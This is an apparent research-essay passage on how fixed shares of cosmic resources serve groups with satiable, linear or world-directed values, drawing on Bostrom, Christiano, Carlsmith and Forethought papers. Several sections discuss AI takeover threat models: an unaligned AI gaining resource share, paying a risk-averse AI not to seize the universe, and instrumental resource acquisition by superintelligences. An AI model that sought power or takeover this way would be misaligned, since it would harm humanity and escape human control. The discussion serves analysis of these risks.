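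Suppose that competition destroys half of the galaxies while every group keeps its 1%. Each group is left with 100 million galaxies. The linear group's score falls by half, from 0.01 to 0.005. The satiable group still has 100 million times what it needs and still scores 1. Its score would fall only if fewer than 100 galaxies were left, after competition had destroyed more than 99.9999995% of them. The anti-torture group gains nothing from the destruction if even one torturer survives.

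In general, the linear group's score is its share multiplied by the fraction of resources that survives. The strategy-stealing assumption covers only the share, so if a race for the stars wasted most of the resources, a linear group could match its rivals at every step and still end up with very little. Such a group has as much reason to prevent the loss of half of all resources as the loss of half its share.

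How much a real race would waste is unknown, and Hanson doesn't estimate the fraction of resources lost. His model does predict large regions full of unused resources behind the frontier, because colonists in a hurry would gain too little from slow projects, such as collecting most of a star's light.

How far colonists travel at a time also matters. *Space races*, a paper about settling the universe quickly, points out that Hanson's colonists make many short hops, so there are many generations in which the fastest can displace the rest. If craft could travel directly to distant galaxies, there would be few generations and less opportunity for such selection. The paper contrasts Hanson's model with an earlier plan for long-range settlement that uses limited resources. But that plan was not designed for speed, and competing colonists might behave differently.

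Physics limits the waste somewhat, because extra energy adds little speed once a craft is close to the speed of light. Raising its speed from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about three and a half times as much energy and shortens the journey by only 0.9%. But 0.9% of a billion-year journey is nine million years, which could easily decide who arrives first, and rivals could also compete by sending more craft. The loss of half of all resources is therefore only an illustration, and the true figure could be far lower or higher.

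### Dividing resources between humans and digital minds

Because satiable groups need so little, some very unequal divisions can be good for everyone. Shulman and Bostrom give an example involving humans and "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that are far better than humans at turning resources into wellbeing. They compare three allocations:

- **A:** humans get 100% of resources.
- **B:** super-beneficiaries get 100%.
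- **C:** super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

For a total utilitarian, B is best, and C is about 99.99% as good. From an ordinary human point of view, A is best, but Shulman and Bostrom suggest that C may be over 90% as good, because digital minds would allow so much wealth to be created. If the resources are the 20 billion galaxies, 0.01% of them is 2 million galaxies, or about one for every 4,000 people alive today.

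The figure of 90% is a rough judgement. It looks too low for people whose wants are entirely satiable, since anyone who could be satisfied with a few stars would be just as happy with C as with A. But a tenth of what people want might grow in proportion to resources, perhaps because they would like humanity to spread as widely as possible. C would then give them all of the satiable nine-tenths and almost none of the rest, or about 90%.

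C is also much better than a coin toss between A and B, which would give each side everything it wanted half the time and little or nothing otherwise, or around 50% on average. With C, the utilitarian gets 99.99% and the humans may get over 90%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that it seems attractive to make C more likely and both A and B less likely. They see this as a hedge against moral error, a way to respect a variety of moral views, and sensible politics.

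The result depends on which group gets the small share. If humans received 99.99% of resources and super-beneficiaries 0.01%, humans would get at most another tenth of what they want compared with the reverse split (C), while the total utilitarian would lose nearly everything. An equal split would be little better, since the utilitarian would lose almost half of the possible value and humans would gain only slightly over C.

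Shulman and Bostrom say the harder problem is keeping such an arrangement stable, so that neither side later overrides the other's interests. Digital minds might outnumber humans and think much faster. One possible solution is to create a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement, though this raises the question of whether it is acceptable to design minds to consent.

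### Epsilon-magnanimity

Some satiable values may have no share of their own, because the people who hold them are powerless or have lost out in the competition. Satisfying these values then depends on the generosity of groups that have resources. Bostrom and colleagues argue that very little generosity is needed when resources are abundant enough. They call this epsilon-magnanimity, after the Greek letter mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small quantity. A future is epsilon-magnanimous if a wide range of satiable values are satisfied whenever a minute fraction of total resources is enough.

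A basic income illustrates the idea. If the world economy grew enough, 5% of GDP could provide every human being with $40,000 a year, along with excellent healthcare and other services. For 7.6 billion people, the incomes alone would cost about $304 trillion a year. For that to be 5% of world GDP, GDP would have to be roughly $6 quadrillion, which is 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, depending on whether one adjusts for price differences between countries.

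An economy of that size is about six doublings away. Over the past century, world GDP per person has doubled about every 35 years, and at that rate six doublings would take about two centuries. But Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate by Hanson that the economy could double every year, or every month, after the arrival of machines with human-level intelligence. The case for a basic income would then be stronger than it is now, because a similar policy today would pay people much less, redistribute a larger part of GDP and might reduce the supply of labour.

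Greater wealth also changes which differences in generosity matter. A poor state would achieve little more by giving 0.1% of its GDP in foreign aid than by giving nothing. If a state were so rich that 0.1% of its GDP could give everyone in the world an excellent life, the difference between 0.1% and nothing would be enormous, while the difference between 0.1% and 10% might hardly matter. Bostrom and colleagues argue that in such a world the most important thing is to minimise the probability that altruism is zero, and that raising its average level matters less.

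They give the example of a planner who cares mostly about people's desire for cheap meat and only slightly about animals. While society is poor, the planner allows factory farming because it keeps the price down. As society gets richer, the higher price of better farming matters less, and eventually even a slight concern for animals is enough to make the planner act against factory farming. A planner with no concern for animals would never reach that point.

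The argument applies only to values that no one directly opposes, where others object only to the resources used. Suppose some people want to preserve a forest and others want to farm the same land. If everyone becomes rich enough, the farmers can grow their food elsewhere, and the conflict disappears. But if one religion wants to build a temple that another regards as a desecration, no amount of wealth will satisfy both. Likewise, preventing torture might take very few resources, but a group that wanted to torture people would still resist.

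Where there is no such opposition, a very small share of resources could satisfy a great many values. If a million different satiable values each required one galaxy, together they would need 0.005% of the affectable universe. Giving that share to the linear group instead would raise its score by only 0.00005.

Bostrom and colleagues write that a future could be epsilon-magnanimous either because many actors with different values each retain some influence or because one extremely powerful actor is personally magnanimous. Competition could bring about the first situation if it were certain to preserve each group's share. A group with enough resources of its own then wouldn't have to rely on anyone's kindness, whereas if a single group won outright, all the others would have to hope that the winner cared about them at least a little.

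### Two meanings of "well served"

A fixed share can serve a group well in two senses. The group might get most of what it wants, or it might get its proportionate part, so that a group with 1% of the resources gets at least 1% of the best outcome by its own standards. A guaranteed 1% serves the satiable group well in both senses, but the linear group only in the second. The anti-torture group gets either all of what it wants or none of it, whatever its share.

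There is a good case for asking whether a group gets most of what it wants, because describing the result as a "proportionate part" makes it easy to miss how much a linear group loses. A linear group with a guaranteed 1% share could have 200 million galaxies full of happy people. By the group's own standards, though, this future is no better than a 1% chance of the best feasible outcome and a 99% chance of extinction. The group would even prefer a 2% chance of the best outcome with extinction otherwise. It therefore has to regard the guaranteed 1% as a loss almost as great as extinction.

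If 100 linear groups want entirely different things, and none of them sees any value in what the others do, their scores can't add up to more than 1. If one group gets more than half of what it wants, the scores of the other 99 add up to less than half. Most of these groups therefore can't get most of what they want, and it seems unfair to criticise share-preserving competition for failing to give it to them. One reason to judge by proportion instead is that every group can meet that standard at once. It is also close to the standard in Christiano's case of the 99% and the 1%.

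A proportionate part can also be well worth having. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a Forethought paper, makes an argument that supports this view, although its main target is a rule that Bostrom calls Maxipok. Under this rule, people who want to do as much good as possible should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Maxipok makes most sense if the future will almost certainly be either extremely good or nearly worthless.

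According to the paper, dividing resources makes intermediate outcomes quite likely. Different groups might control different regions of space, roughly in proportion to their power when settlement begins, and individuals might split their own resources between selfish and moral purposes. Some groups would produce whatever is best, which the paper calls "valorium", and others would produce something else. The total value could then be anywhere from almost nothing to the maximum, depending on how much of the universe the valorium producers control.

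This remains true even if valorium is a thousand times as valuable per unit of resources as what the other groups make. If its producers control 1% of the universe, the future has about 1.1% of the maximum value. If they control 10%, it has about 10.1%, and if they control half, just over 50%. For somebody with a linear value, moving one percentage point of the universe's resources to valorium producers is worth nearly as much as raising the probability of the best outcome, rather than extinction, by one percentage point.

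In the paper's example, these two sorts of improvement conflict. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but it would make civilisation 5% less valuable for the rest of time. Under Maxipok, the government is the better choice. But if survival without the government has a value of 1, the expected value is 0.99 without it and 0.95 with it. The satiable group would choose the government if the 5% loss consisted entirely of distant galaxies it had no use for, because its expected value would then be 1 with the government and 0.99 without it.

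The paper expresses less confidence that dividing resources leads to intermediate outcomes if value has a low upper limit. A fairly small part of the universe might then be enough to get close to the limit, so it wouldn't matter much how other groups used the rest, provided they didn't produce things that are actively bad. If they did, and there is no limit to how bad things can get, the overall value could be negative.

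Under some resource-satiable values, a very small amount of badness could spoil the future. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a view that sets separate limits on good and bad things and treats them symmetrically, and on which one flourishing solar system is at least halfway to the limit on good. If one part in 10²² of a civilisation spread across 10²² stars is bad, that adds up to a solar system's worth of bad things, which is at least halfway to the limit on bad. The future then achieves at most half of the possible value, even if everything else is perfect. A group with this view could own far more resources than it needs and still lose half of what it wants because of what happens around one star in another group's territory.

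## When does a fixed share fail a value about the whole world?

A fixed share lets a group decide what happens in its own galaxies. This is enough to satisfy some values about the whole world and nearly useless for others. Suppose again that 100 groups have 200 million galaxies each:

| What the group wants | Example | What a 1% share secures |
|---|---|---|
| Something exists somewhere | At least one thriving human civilisation | Everything the group wants |
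| Something happens nowhere | No torture anywhere | Nothing, unless the other 99 groups also refrain |
| An average or proportion reaches some level | Most of the cosmos stays a nature preserve | Usually little, unless many other groups help |
| The total is as large as possible | As many happy lives as possible, whoever creates them | A hundredth of the maximum, plus or minus what others produce |

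A "somewhere" condition works much like a satiable value. One galaxy is ample for a thriving human civilisation, so a group that wants at least one such civilisation to exist can provide it whatever the other groups do. This group is safer than one that wants a home for its own members, because another group's civilisation would also satisfy it. Even if it lost all its galaxies, and each of the other 99 groups had only an independent 10% chance of sustaining such a civilisation, the chance that at least one would succeed is 99.997%.

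Whether a "nowhere" condition is met depends on the worst-behaved group instead of the best. Raising each group's chance of refraining from torture from 95%, as in the earlier example of a war, to 99.9% would raise the chance that all 99 refrain from 0.6% to 91%. The number of owners also matters. If eight billion individuals divided the 20 billion galaxies equally, a 90% chance of a universe without torture would require each owner's chance of ever torturing anyone to be at most about 1 in 76 billion. These figures assume that the owners choose independently, which is too pessimistic if common laws or customs guide them.

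If a value requires a certain proportion of the whole world to be a certain way, a group with a smaller share depends on what other groups do with theirs. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill mention environmentalist and suffering-focused views on which the only good outcome might be to keep most of the accessible cosmos as an eternal nature preserve. If 100 groups each hold 1%, a group with such a view can leave its own galaxies alone, but at least 50 of the other 99 would have to do the same.

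If the condition concerns people instead of territory, a small group can also create more people. Suppose a group with 1% of all galaxies cares about average wellbeing. Its own members have a wellbeing of 10 and everyone else has 2. If all galaxies are equally populous, the average is 2.08. If the group fits 100 times as many people into each of its galaxies, its members become just over half of the population and the average rises to about 6. But a rival with many unhappy members could lower the average in the same way.

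A group that cares about totals gets what it produces itself plus whatever others happen to produce. Its score is

v = s + (1 − s)·f,

where s is its share, which it uses as well as possible, and f is the value the other groups produce per galaxy, as a fraction of the most a galaxy could produce. With a 1% share, the group scores 0.505 if the others do half as well as possible. An increase of one percentage point in f is worth almost as much to the group as doubling its share.

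The fraction f can also be negative. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, points out that self-interested people might create bad lives, such as those of digital servants, for their own benefit. How much this matters depends on how heavily bad things weigh. A note in the paper considers a future in which 1% of all resources go towards the worst possible things. If good and bad weigh equally, this makes the future only two percentage points worse, but if bad things weigh 100 times as much, the future is worse than extinction. The example is about threats that are carried out, but the arithmetic is the same for any motive.

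### Does one bad star spoil the universe?

In these totals, each unit of bad cancels a fixed amount of good. If there is a limit to how good things can get, it matters whether one applies the limit before or after subtracting the bad from the good. Moorhouse and MacAskill call these methods separate and joint aggregation. Separate aggregation applies a bounded function to the total good and to the total bad, then adds the results. Joint aggregation subtracts the bad from the good, then applies the function to the difference.

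The smooth curve with k at one star illustrates the difference. If x is the number of stars' worth of good, its value is

v(x) = x/(1 + x),

and the same number of stars' worth of bad has a value of −x/(1 + x). Suppose humanity can produce either ten units of good and one of bad, or five units of good and none of bad. The second option scores 5/6, or 0.83, on both methods. The first scores 10/11 − 1/2, or 0.41, if one counts separately, and 9/10 if one counts jointly. The methods therefore disagree about which option is better.

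The disagreement is much larger for a civilisation that fills all 10²² stars of the affectable universe:

| Stars devoted to bad things | Value, counting separately | Value, counting jointly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 40% of all stars | 0 | 1 |
| 50% of all stars | 0 | 0 |

The values are rounded, but the rounding errors are tiny. One star in 10²² is the same fraction as four millionths of a cent out of the world's present wealth, which Moorhouse and MacAskill put at $400 trillion.

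A group that counts separately can therefore lose half of what it wants because of one star in somebody else's territory. More resources wouldn't help, because the group is already at the limit on good. It would do better, scoring 0.99, with just 100 stars in an otherwise empty universe. Share-preserving competition doesn't prevent the loss and even protects the other owner's claim to the star.

A single star could matter so much because a star's worth of good, in this example, is something like the whole five-billion-year history of "Common-sense Eutopia", with a hundred billion people alive at any time. A star's worth of bad is presumably misery on the same scale, which is an enormous amount of suffering even though it is a tiny part of what exists. Compared with that, the cruelty of human history so far would barely count. *Convergence and Compromise* notes that on some other views an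 atrocity permanently lowers the value of the best future still attainable, since later good can't fully make up for it, but treats this as probably of little practical importance.

The result still holds with a higher limit on bad. If good and bad still weigh equally when there is little of either, raising that limit increases the loss from the first bad star from 0.5 towards 1. Raising the limit on good would help, but a high enough limit makes the value practically linear in resources again, and then the group needs most of the universe.

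The joint method is far easier to satisfy, since it requires only that good outweigh bad by a modest number of stars. But it has a problem that Moorhouse and MacAskill call "scale tipping". If half of a vast civilisation is good and half is equally bad, the future is worth no more than extinction. Adding nine good stars raises its score to 0.9. It seems strange that such a small change in a universe with so much misery could turn a worthless future into a near-best one.

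Counting good and bad separately also causes a problem if there is a limit on bad. Suppose a universe contains 999 bad stars and nothing good, and its score is −0.999. Adding one good star and a quadrillion bad ones would raise the score to about −0.5, so under this view we should add them. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is totally wrong, and conclude that the least implausible bounded views may be those that count separately and set no meaningful limit on bad. Groups with small shares can do the most damage under these views. If each bad star subtracts 1, the first cancels all the good in the universe, and the second makes the future as much worse than extinction as the best feasible future is better than extinction.

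### Meddling and spite

Christiano calls preferences about what other groups do with their own resources "meddling preferences". They aren't necessarily bad, since the term covers the wish that nobody anywhere tortures prisoners as well as the wish that the neighbours worship a different god.

The symmetry argument for fixed shares fails when groups have meddling values, which concern what happens in other groups' shares as well as their own. Taylor's theorem applies only when the total is fixed. Shares of the universe always add up to the same total, but scores under meddling values don't. If all 100 groups want a universe without torture, their scores add up to 100 when nobody tortures anyone and to 0 when somebody does. A group with a guaranteed share therefore isn't guaranteed any particular score.

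Caring about a rival's success can also change the shares themselves. Wei Dai gave an example in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*. Two players, A and B, are competing to control the future. A values its own victory at 3 and B's at 2. B values its own victory at 3 and A's at 0. Both value mutual defeat at 0. The game has three stages:

1. A may surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and otherwise makes both players lose.
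2. If A passes, B has the same choice, with a 60% chance that B wins.
3. If both pass, each player has a 50% chance of winning.

At the second stage, B would press the button, since 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than the 1.5 it expects from passing. A can foresee this, so passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, while pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2. So A surrenders and B gets everything.

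If A had cared only about its own victory, it would have pressed the button and had a 60% chance of winning. It gives up because it also values B's victory and doesn't want to risk mutual defeat. This isn't clearly a bad result for A, which is certain to get two-thirds of what it wants, though it keeps no share. But it shows that a group with values about the whole world may not even try to keep its share.

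Groups that want others to have less cause a different problem. Finnveden's comment on Christiano's post, *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, points out that they may try to reduce the total amount of resources. They needn't hate the others. *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of someone who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has. Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention that many moral perspectives in history treated the dominance of one's own religion, nation or empire as the crucial thing. Several groups can't all be dominant, and if competition preserves everyone's share, those that start behind stay behind.

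Suppose one group has 60 galaxies and a rival has 40. The rival finds a weapon that destroys two of the larger group's galaxies and one of the rival's own. Using it leaves 58 galaxies against 39, so the gap narrows from 20 to 19 and the rival's share rises from 40% to 40.2%. If the rival wants to catch up, it has gained, even though it has fewer galaxies. The larger group could build the same weapon, but if all it wants is happy lives, it wouldn't benefit, because every use would leave it with fewer galaxies to put them in.

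The philosopher Robert Nozick faced a similar problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He proposed a minimal state in which people could form whatever communities they liked, much as a fixed share gives each group some territory to run in its own way. Nozick distinguished three attitudes to other communities. Existentialists are neutral about how others live, missionaries want others to join them voluntarily, and imperialists want "the forcing of everyone into one pattern of community" (quoted in Econlib's *Subversive Innovation*).

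The framework can give even imperialists a community they would not want to leave. But, as Ralf Bader explains in *The framework for utopia*, it can't give them the world they want, and missionaries are also dissatisfied while anyone disagrees with them. Bader argues that preferences about one's own community are the largest non-arbitrary set that can, in principle, all be satisfied together. Satisfying one preference about other people's communities often means frustrating many others, though such preferences can be compatible if everyone happens to want the same thing. A group with a "nowhere" condition has to hope for such agreement or find a way to bring it about.

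### Will other groups respect a prohibition?

One reason for hope is that many prohibitions take very few resources to respect. *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of digital beings. Even if most people care little about their welfare, a minority that cares could probably bargain for large improvements, provided these take few enough resources. A ban on torture similarly leaves a group that wants happy lives, for example, with practically everything it had before.

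But the size of the loss depends on what is prohibited. A ban on settling other star systems would take nearly everything from the same group, so the nature preserve is much harder to secure than an end to torture. Moorhouse and MacAskill also raise the possibility that death is intrinsically bad and that a digital being dies when it stops running. Preventing all such deaths could be very expensive for an economy that runs digital workers for one task and then shuts them down.

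A value that requires no torture anywhere can fail even if groups would give up little by avoiding torture, because that can make torture rare but doesn't guarantee that there is none. This matters less for a group that cares about the total amount of torture, since it gains whenever somebody decides against an act of torture.

A second reason for hope is that few groups may want to do what is prohibited. This is plausible for torture as an end in itself, but a lot of suffering is a by-product of something else that people want. Hardly anyone who eats chicken wants the birds to suffer, yet factory farming, which didn't exist in 1900, was killing over 70 billion land animals a year by 2025. *Convergence and Compromise* observes that much past progress against cruelty came from groups that spoke up for themselves, for instance through protests and strikes. Chickens can't do this, and future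 designers could make digital minds that never complain. So the amount of suffering also depends on how many groups would notice it and care enough to stop causing it.

The same reply is much weaker for conditions about how people should live. Some conservatives see widespread sex before marriage as part of a moral catastrophe, and opponents of abortion see a catastrophe in the more than 70 million abortions each year. Meeting these conditions would require a large number of people to change, and many of them think they are doing nothing wrong.

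### What a majority can forbid

A majority can forbid a practice as well as compete with those who engage in it, so it doesn't have to rely on the goodwill of others. In the 19th century, the Mormon Church defended polygamy as part of its religion, but the US federal government put intense pressure on it to stop. In 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a divine revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. British pressure similarly led many countries to abolish slave trading and ownership. As *Convergence and Compromise* notes, outward conformity can eventually change what people believe, and the prohibition then needs little enforcement.

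Enforcing a rule across billions of light years would be far harder, because a violation in a distant galaxy could be billions of years old by the time anyone saw it. A majority would probably have to act before settlement began, perhaps by controlling what sort of AI the settlers took with them. This would also take resources, and every group that supported the ban would benefit whether or not it contributed. Finnveden raised this problem for preventing extinction, arguing that smaller groups have less incentive to contribute and may end up with a disproportionate share of resources by leaving larger groups to do so.

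Prohibition is also in tension with a fixed share, which assumes that the majority doesn't use its size against minorities. A majority strong enough to police how everyone uses their galaxies might also be strong enough to take the galaxies. At best, it would leave minorities all their resources and forbid only a few uses of them.

Even this restraint might not protect a minority, because the majority could forbid what the minority values most. *Convergence and Compromise* lists this as one way the most valuable futures could become unattainable. Its present-day example is that most rich countries criminalise the distribution of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which are arguably not very harmful to society and which a minority values highly, though most people don't.

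Linear groups could lose the most from such a ban because, on their view, the best use of resources may be far better than almost any other. Suppose a group with 1% of the universe wants to fill it with machines that feel intense bliss and do nothing else. The majority finds this repugnant and bans it. If the best permitted use produces only a hundredth as much value per galaxy, the group's score falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, even though it keeps all 200 million of its galaxies. A ban can also hurt satiable groups. A community that wants above all to practise polygamy needs only one planet, but a universal ban would prevent it from doing so anywhere.

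The economist Amartya Sen discussed a milder version of this problem in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). A common objection to majority decision is that it is illiberal. If someone prefers pink walls to white ones, society should let them have pink walls, even if most people would prefer white. Sen applies the same reasoning to whether one sleeps on one's back or belly. The natural remedy is to exempt some choices from voting, but groups would have to agree on which ones.

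Nozick's framework suggests forbidding only coercion. Bader argues that this doesn't require another moral assumption, because a world can't be the best possible one for everybody if some people are in their communities only because others force them to be. The rule would forbid torturing people who want to leave, but it would allow pink walls, polygamy among willing adults and probably the bliss machines. It would help a group that wants most of the cosmos to stay empty much less, since settling an uninhabited galaxy coerces nobody. Nor does it clearly forbid creating a digital servant designed to enjoy its work. Someone who thinks such servitude is wrong would still want a ban, while the servant's owner could compare the ban to a vote on what colour people's walls should be.

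## Can a group that needs little keep its share against groups that want as much as possible?

A group that already has what it needs may stop trying to get more while its rivals carry on. The most ordinary way to fall behind is to save less than they do. In an example of Christiano's, an AI with 1% of the world's resources spends everything on gaining future influence. Humans own the other 99%, but they spend only a tenth of it that way and consume the rest. If influence is proportional to what each side spends on it, the AI's share rises to

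0.01/(0.01 + 0.099) ≈ 9%.

Christiano regarded this as a one-time advantage. He suggested counting only the part of people's preferences that concerns the long run. Humans then start with a 91% share instead of 99%, but they can still match whatever the AI does from then on.

Wei Dai thought this was too glib, because even a one-time advantage could lose much of the universe's potential value. People might wish on reflection that they had cared far more about the long run, and the AI would have gained from their mistake. The fall from 99% to 91% is 1.6 billion of the 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe. If humans spent only a hundredth of their resources on future influence, the AI would end up with half of everything. Christiano replied that he also worried about people who don't understand or care about the long run, particularly that they might hand their resources to an unaligned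 AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

The loss happens only once if a group's needs stay the same as it gets richer, but it repeats every year if the group's spending rises in proportion to its wealth. Suppose a community and its rival have $100 million each and earn 5% a year. The rival reinvests everything, while the community spends $4 million a year on living well. This is equivalent to the community setting aside $80 million to pay its bills forever and investing the other $20 million. Its wealth gradually falls towards a fifth of the rival's, but never below that. If the community instead spent 4% of its wealth each year, it would have only 2% of the rival's wealth after a century, and that percentage would keep falling.

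Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers whether patience could eventually favour good values. Most people would rather consume now than later, so those who don't discount the future save more, and their share of resources grows. Altruists may be among them, because saving lets them help more people, and they may also choose to have more children. But a patient group could equally well be selfish or committed to a misguided ideology. The effect may also come too late to matter if people soon make the major decisions about the future and those decisions last.

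Satiable groups can be patient too. A community that wants to live well around the Sun for as long as it shines has to plan for five billion years. Someone with unlimited wants can also be impatient, for example by wanting as much luxury as possible this year.

### How much share can a satiable group lose?

A satiable group that does fall behind can keep losing share for a long time before it loses anything it wants, whereas a linear group loses half the value it gets from its resources the first time its share halves. If the satiable group starts with 1% of the affectable universe and needs one galaxy, its share can fall by a factor of 200 million, or about 28 halvings, before it has less than it needs.

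| Yearly fall in share | Time until a linear group has lost half its value | Time until the satiable group is down to one galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 690 years | 19,000 years |
| 1% | 69 years | 1,900 years |
| 5% | 14 years | 370 years |

Even 19,000 years is short compared with the billions of years it would take to settle distant galaxies, so a small but permanent disadvantage in growth would eventually matter even to the satiable group. A growth disadvantage could also matter very soon. If the world economy doubled every month, as Hanson thought it might one day, the share of a group that stopped growing altogether would halve 28 times in a little over two years.

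A satiable group needs a fixed amount of resources that nobody can take away, so a falling share does no harm in itself. While the total is growing, a group can keep everything it has and still own a shrinking fraction of the total. A community that owns the Solar System and wants nothing else is no worse off when other people settle the Andromeda galaxy. But a community that hopes to buy a galaxy later will have to bid against groups that have grown much richer in the meantime, so it should buy early if anyone is selling.

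### What does security cost?

Hunter-gatherers needed little and lost most of what they had. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses them as an example of competition leading to a result that almost nobody would have chosen. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die.

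Assadi describes three conditions that might prevent this from happening again. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted, many separate powers could agree not to use them, or defence could be so much easier than attack that local communities could ignore competition and live as they liked. The last condition would help a satiable group most, since the group wouldn't need anyone else's cooperation.

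How easy defence must be for a small group to keep its share depends on how many resources an attack uses up. Suppose an attacker must use up ten galaxies' worth of its own resources to overcome each galaxy's worth of defences. If a group lives in one galaxy and devotes a tenth of that galaxy's resources to defence, an attacker would use up as much in conquering the galaxy as the galaxy is worth. An attacker of any size that only wants resources would do better to go elsewhere.

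This reasoning fails if a winning fleet survives to fight again, because an attacker with overwhelming force loses very little. The group then needs enough defences to hold off everything its strongest neighbour could send. Suppose the group has 1% of the universe, or 200 million galaxies, and the neighbour has 40%, or 8 billion. If defenders can hold off 100 times their own resources, the group needs 80 million galaxies' worth of defences. If they can hold off only 40 times their own resources, it needs all 200 million. If defenders have no advantage, the group cannot defend itself alone. If it had let its holdings shrink to the one galaxy it needs, it would be safe only if defenders could hold off 8 billion times their own resources.

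Nobody knows what the ratio would be. Carlsmith said in his July 2025 talk that people often tell him they are confident that space warfare favours the defender, but he sounded more surprised than persuaded.

A satiable group can spend almost all of its share on defence without giving up anything it wants, whereas a linear group that spends half its galaxies on defence loses half its value. If the two groups have equal shares, the satiable group should therefore be harder to conquer. It becomes an easy target only if it gives up its surplus because it has no use for it besides defence.

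A satiable group is also easier to threaten. A linear group that loses one galaxy out of 200 million has lost almost nothing, but a satiable group whose members all live in one galaxy would give up the other 199,999,999 to save it. Carlsmith lists the need to protect frail biological humans as a possible weakness of this sort. A group can reduce the danger by building spare homes, though these are little use to people who care about the Earth in particular. If each home has an independent 10% chance of destruction, the chance of losing all of eight homes is one in 100 million.

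Stronger groups with linear values may not leave a satiable group alone just because it needs little, since they would have a use for every galaxy they gave away. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* makes a similar argument about AI. The essay compares asking superintelligent AI to leave the Earth its sunlight with asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. He would say no, even though the request is for less than a two-billionth of his wealth.

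The comparison is less convincing when the small group already owns what it needs. Arnault won't give a stranger $77, but he doesn't take $77 from strangers either, and the law would protect them if he tried. Large owners benefit from such laws too. If the strongest groups could seize the property of the weakest, the groups in the middle would have reason to fear they were next. A satiable group may therefore be quite safe while many powers of similar strength watch one another, but in much more danger if one becomes strong enough to ignore the others.

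### Why a group that has enough may want more

A group that must spend its surplus on defence has a reason to want a larger surplus. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent with nearly any goal has a reason to want more resources. An agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet could still use the resources of other star systems to strengthen the planet's defences, or to run computers that work out how to use the planet better. Once the agent can build probes that copy themselves, launching a single successful one could eventually give it the resources of much of the observable universe. Because extra resources would take so little effort to collect, collecting them could be worthwhile even if they hardly helped.

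An agent with a modest goal may also want extra resources, beyond those it needs for defence, to check that it has met the goal. Bostrom imagines an agent whose sole goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can recount them in case it made a mistake, then run more tests. Each test does less good than the one before, but if the agent maximises expected utility and has nothing better to do with its resources, it will keep testing and acquiring more resources for further tests.

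The condition about having nothing better to do matters because it means a small downside can be enough to stop the agent. Suppose a satiable group has a 1% chance of losing its home if it uses one galaxy's worth of resources for defence, and the risk falls in proportion as it uses more. With 200 million galaxies, the risk is 1 in 20 billion, and with twice as many it is 1 in 40 billion. The group should accept another 200 million galaxies if taking them has no downside, but it shouldn't fight for them if the war brings even a one in a billion chance of losing its home. A linear group would fight for them, since doubling its galaxies would double its value.

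*Risk-Averse AIs* relies on this difference. It considers an AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe, which believes there is a 51% chance that humans will actually pay it what they promise. If the AI's value is linear in resources, humans have to offer it about half the universe or more. But if its value for w dollars is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

which levels off after a few hundred dollars, an offer of about $394 is enough. An AI whose value levels off 10,000 times more slowly would want $3.94 million, which is still practically nothing compared with half the universe.

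These offers work only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful takeover. A satiable group deciding whether to live in peace compares probabilities in the same way. If attackers have a large advantage, the group might have a 95% chance of keeping its home if it stays at peace and a 96% chance if it launches a surprise attack on its neighbour. It would then attack, even though it has no use for anything the neighbour owns.

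Bostrom's argument is mainly about a single superintelligent agent with no serious rivals. He acknowledged that competition complicates it in ways nobody fully understands, and that an agent that starts late may find everything already taken. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's later book, suggests that agents are less likely to make ambitious investments if they dislike risk, have short time horizons or have goals that take few resources to fulfil. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the use of this sort of argument to show that advanced AI would seek power. At most, such arguments show that more resources would be useful to a satiable group, not that the group would take them from others.

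### Locust-like values

The groups considered so far all want resources in order to do something with them. Carlsmith described a harder competitor, a group with what he called locust-like values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, such a group might burn nearly all of it to travel 1% faster to the next one.

This is different from the wasteful races in Hanson's model of space colonisation, where colonists with other aims could all gain by agreeing to slow down. Someone who wants happy lives could make such an agreement even with an AI that wants only paperclips, because both would rather keep the galaxies than burn them. Locusts have no reason to agree, because they want to burn galaxies. Carlsmith pointed out that one can't negotiate an end to an arms race with them either, because they like building weapons.

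A linear group can't win this race by copying the locusts. If it burns every galaxy it reaches, it may keep up with them, but it will have nothing left to fill with happy lives and its score will be 0. If it burns 90% of each galaxy and fills the rest with happy lives, it can't score more than 0.1 even if it reaches every galaxy. It will also still be slower than locusts that burn everything.

A satiable group can go much further. It could burn 199,999,999 of its 200 million galaxies and still have everything it wants. But it has to keep the last one as a home and defend it against locusts looking for fuel. It also has to make sure that its ships keep their original goals. Some of the ships' descendants may gradually stop sending anything home, which will leave them more to spend on expansion. Assadi discusses this kind of selection, in which colonisers that use resources for anything except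 copying themselves and claiming more space might slowly lose out to those that don't. Goals that no longer help them might disappear, as the feet of whales did. The ships' descendants could then spread successfully as locusts while the group loses its home.

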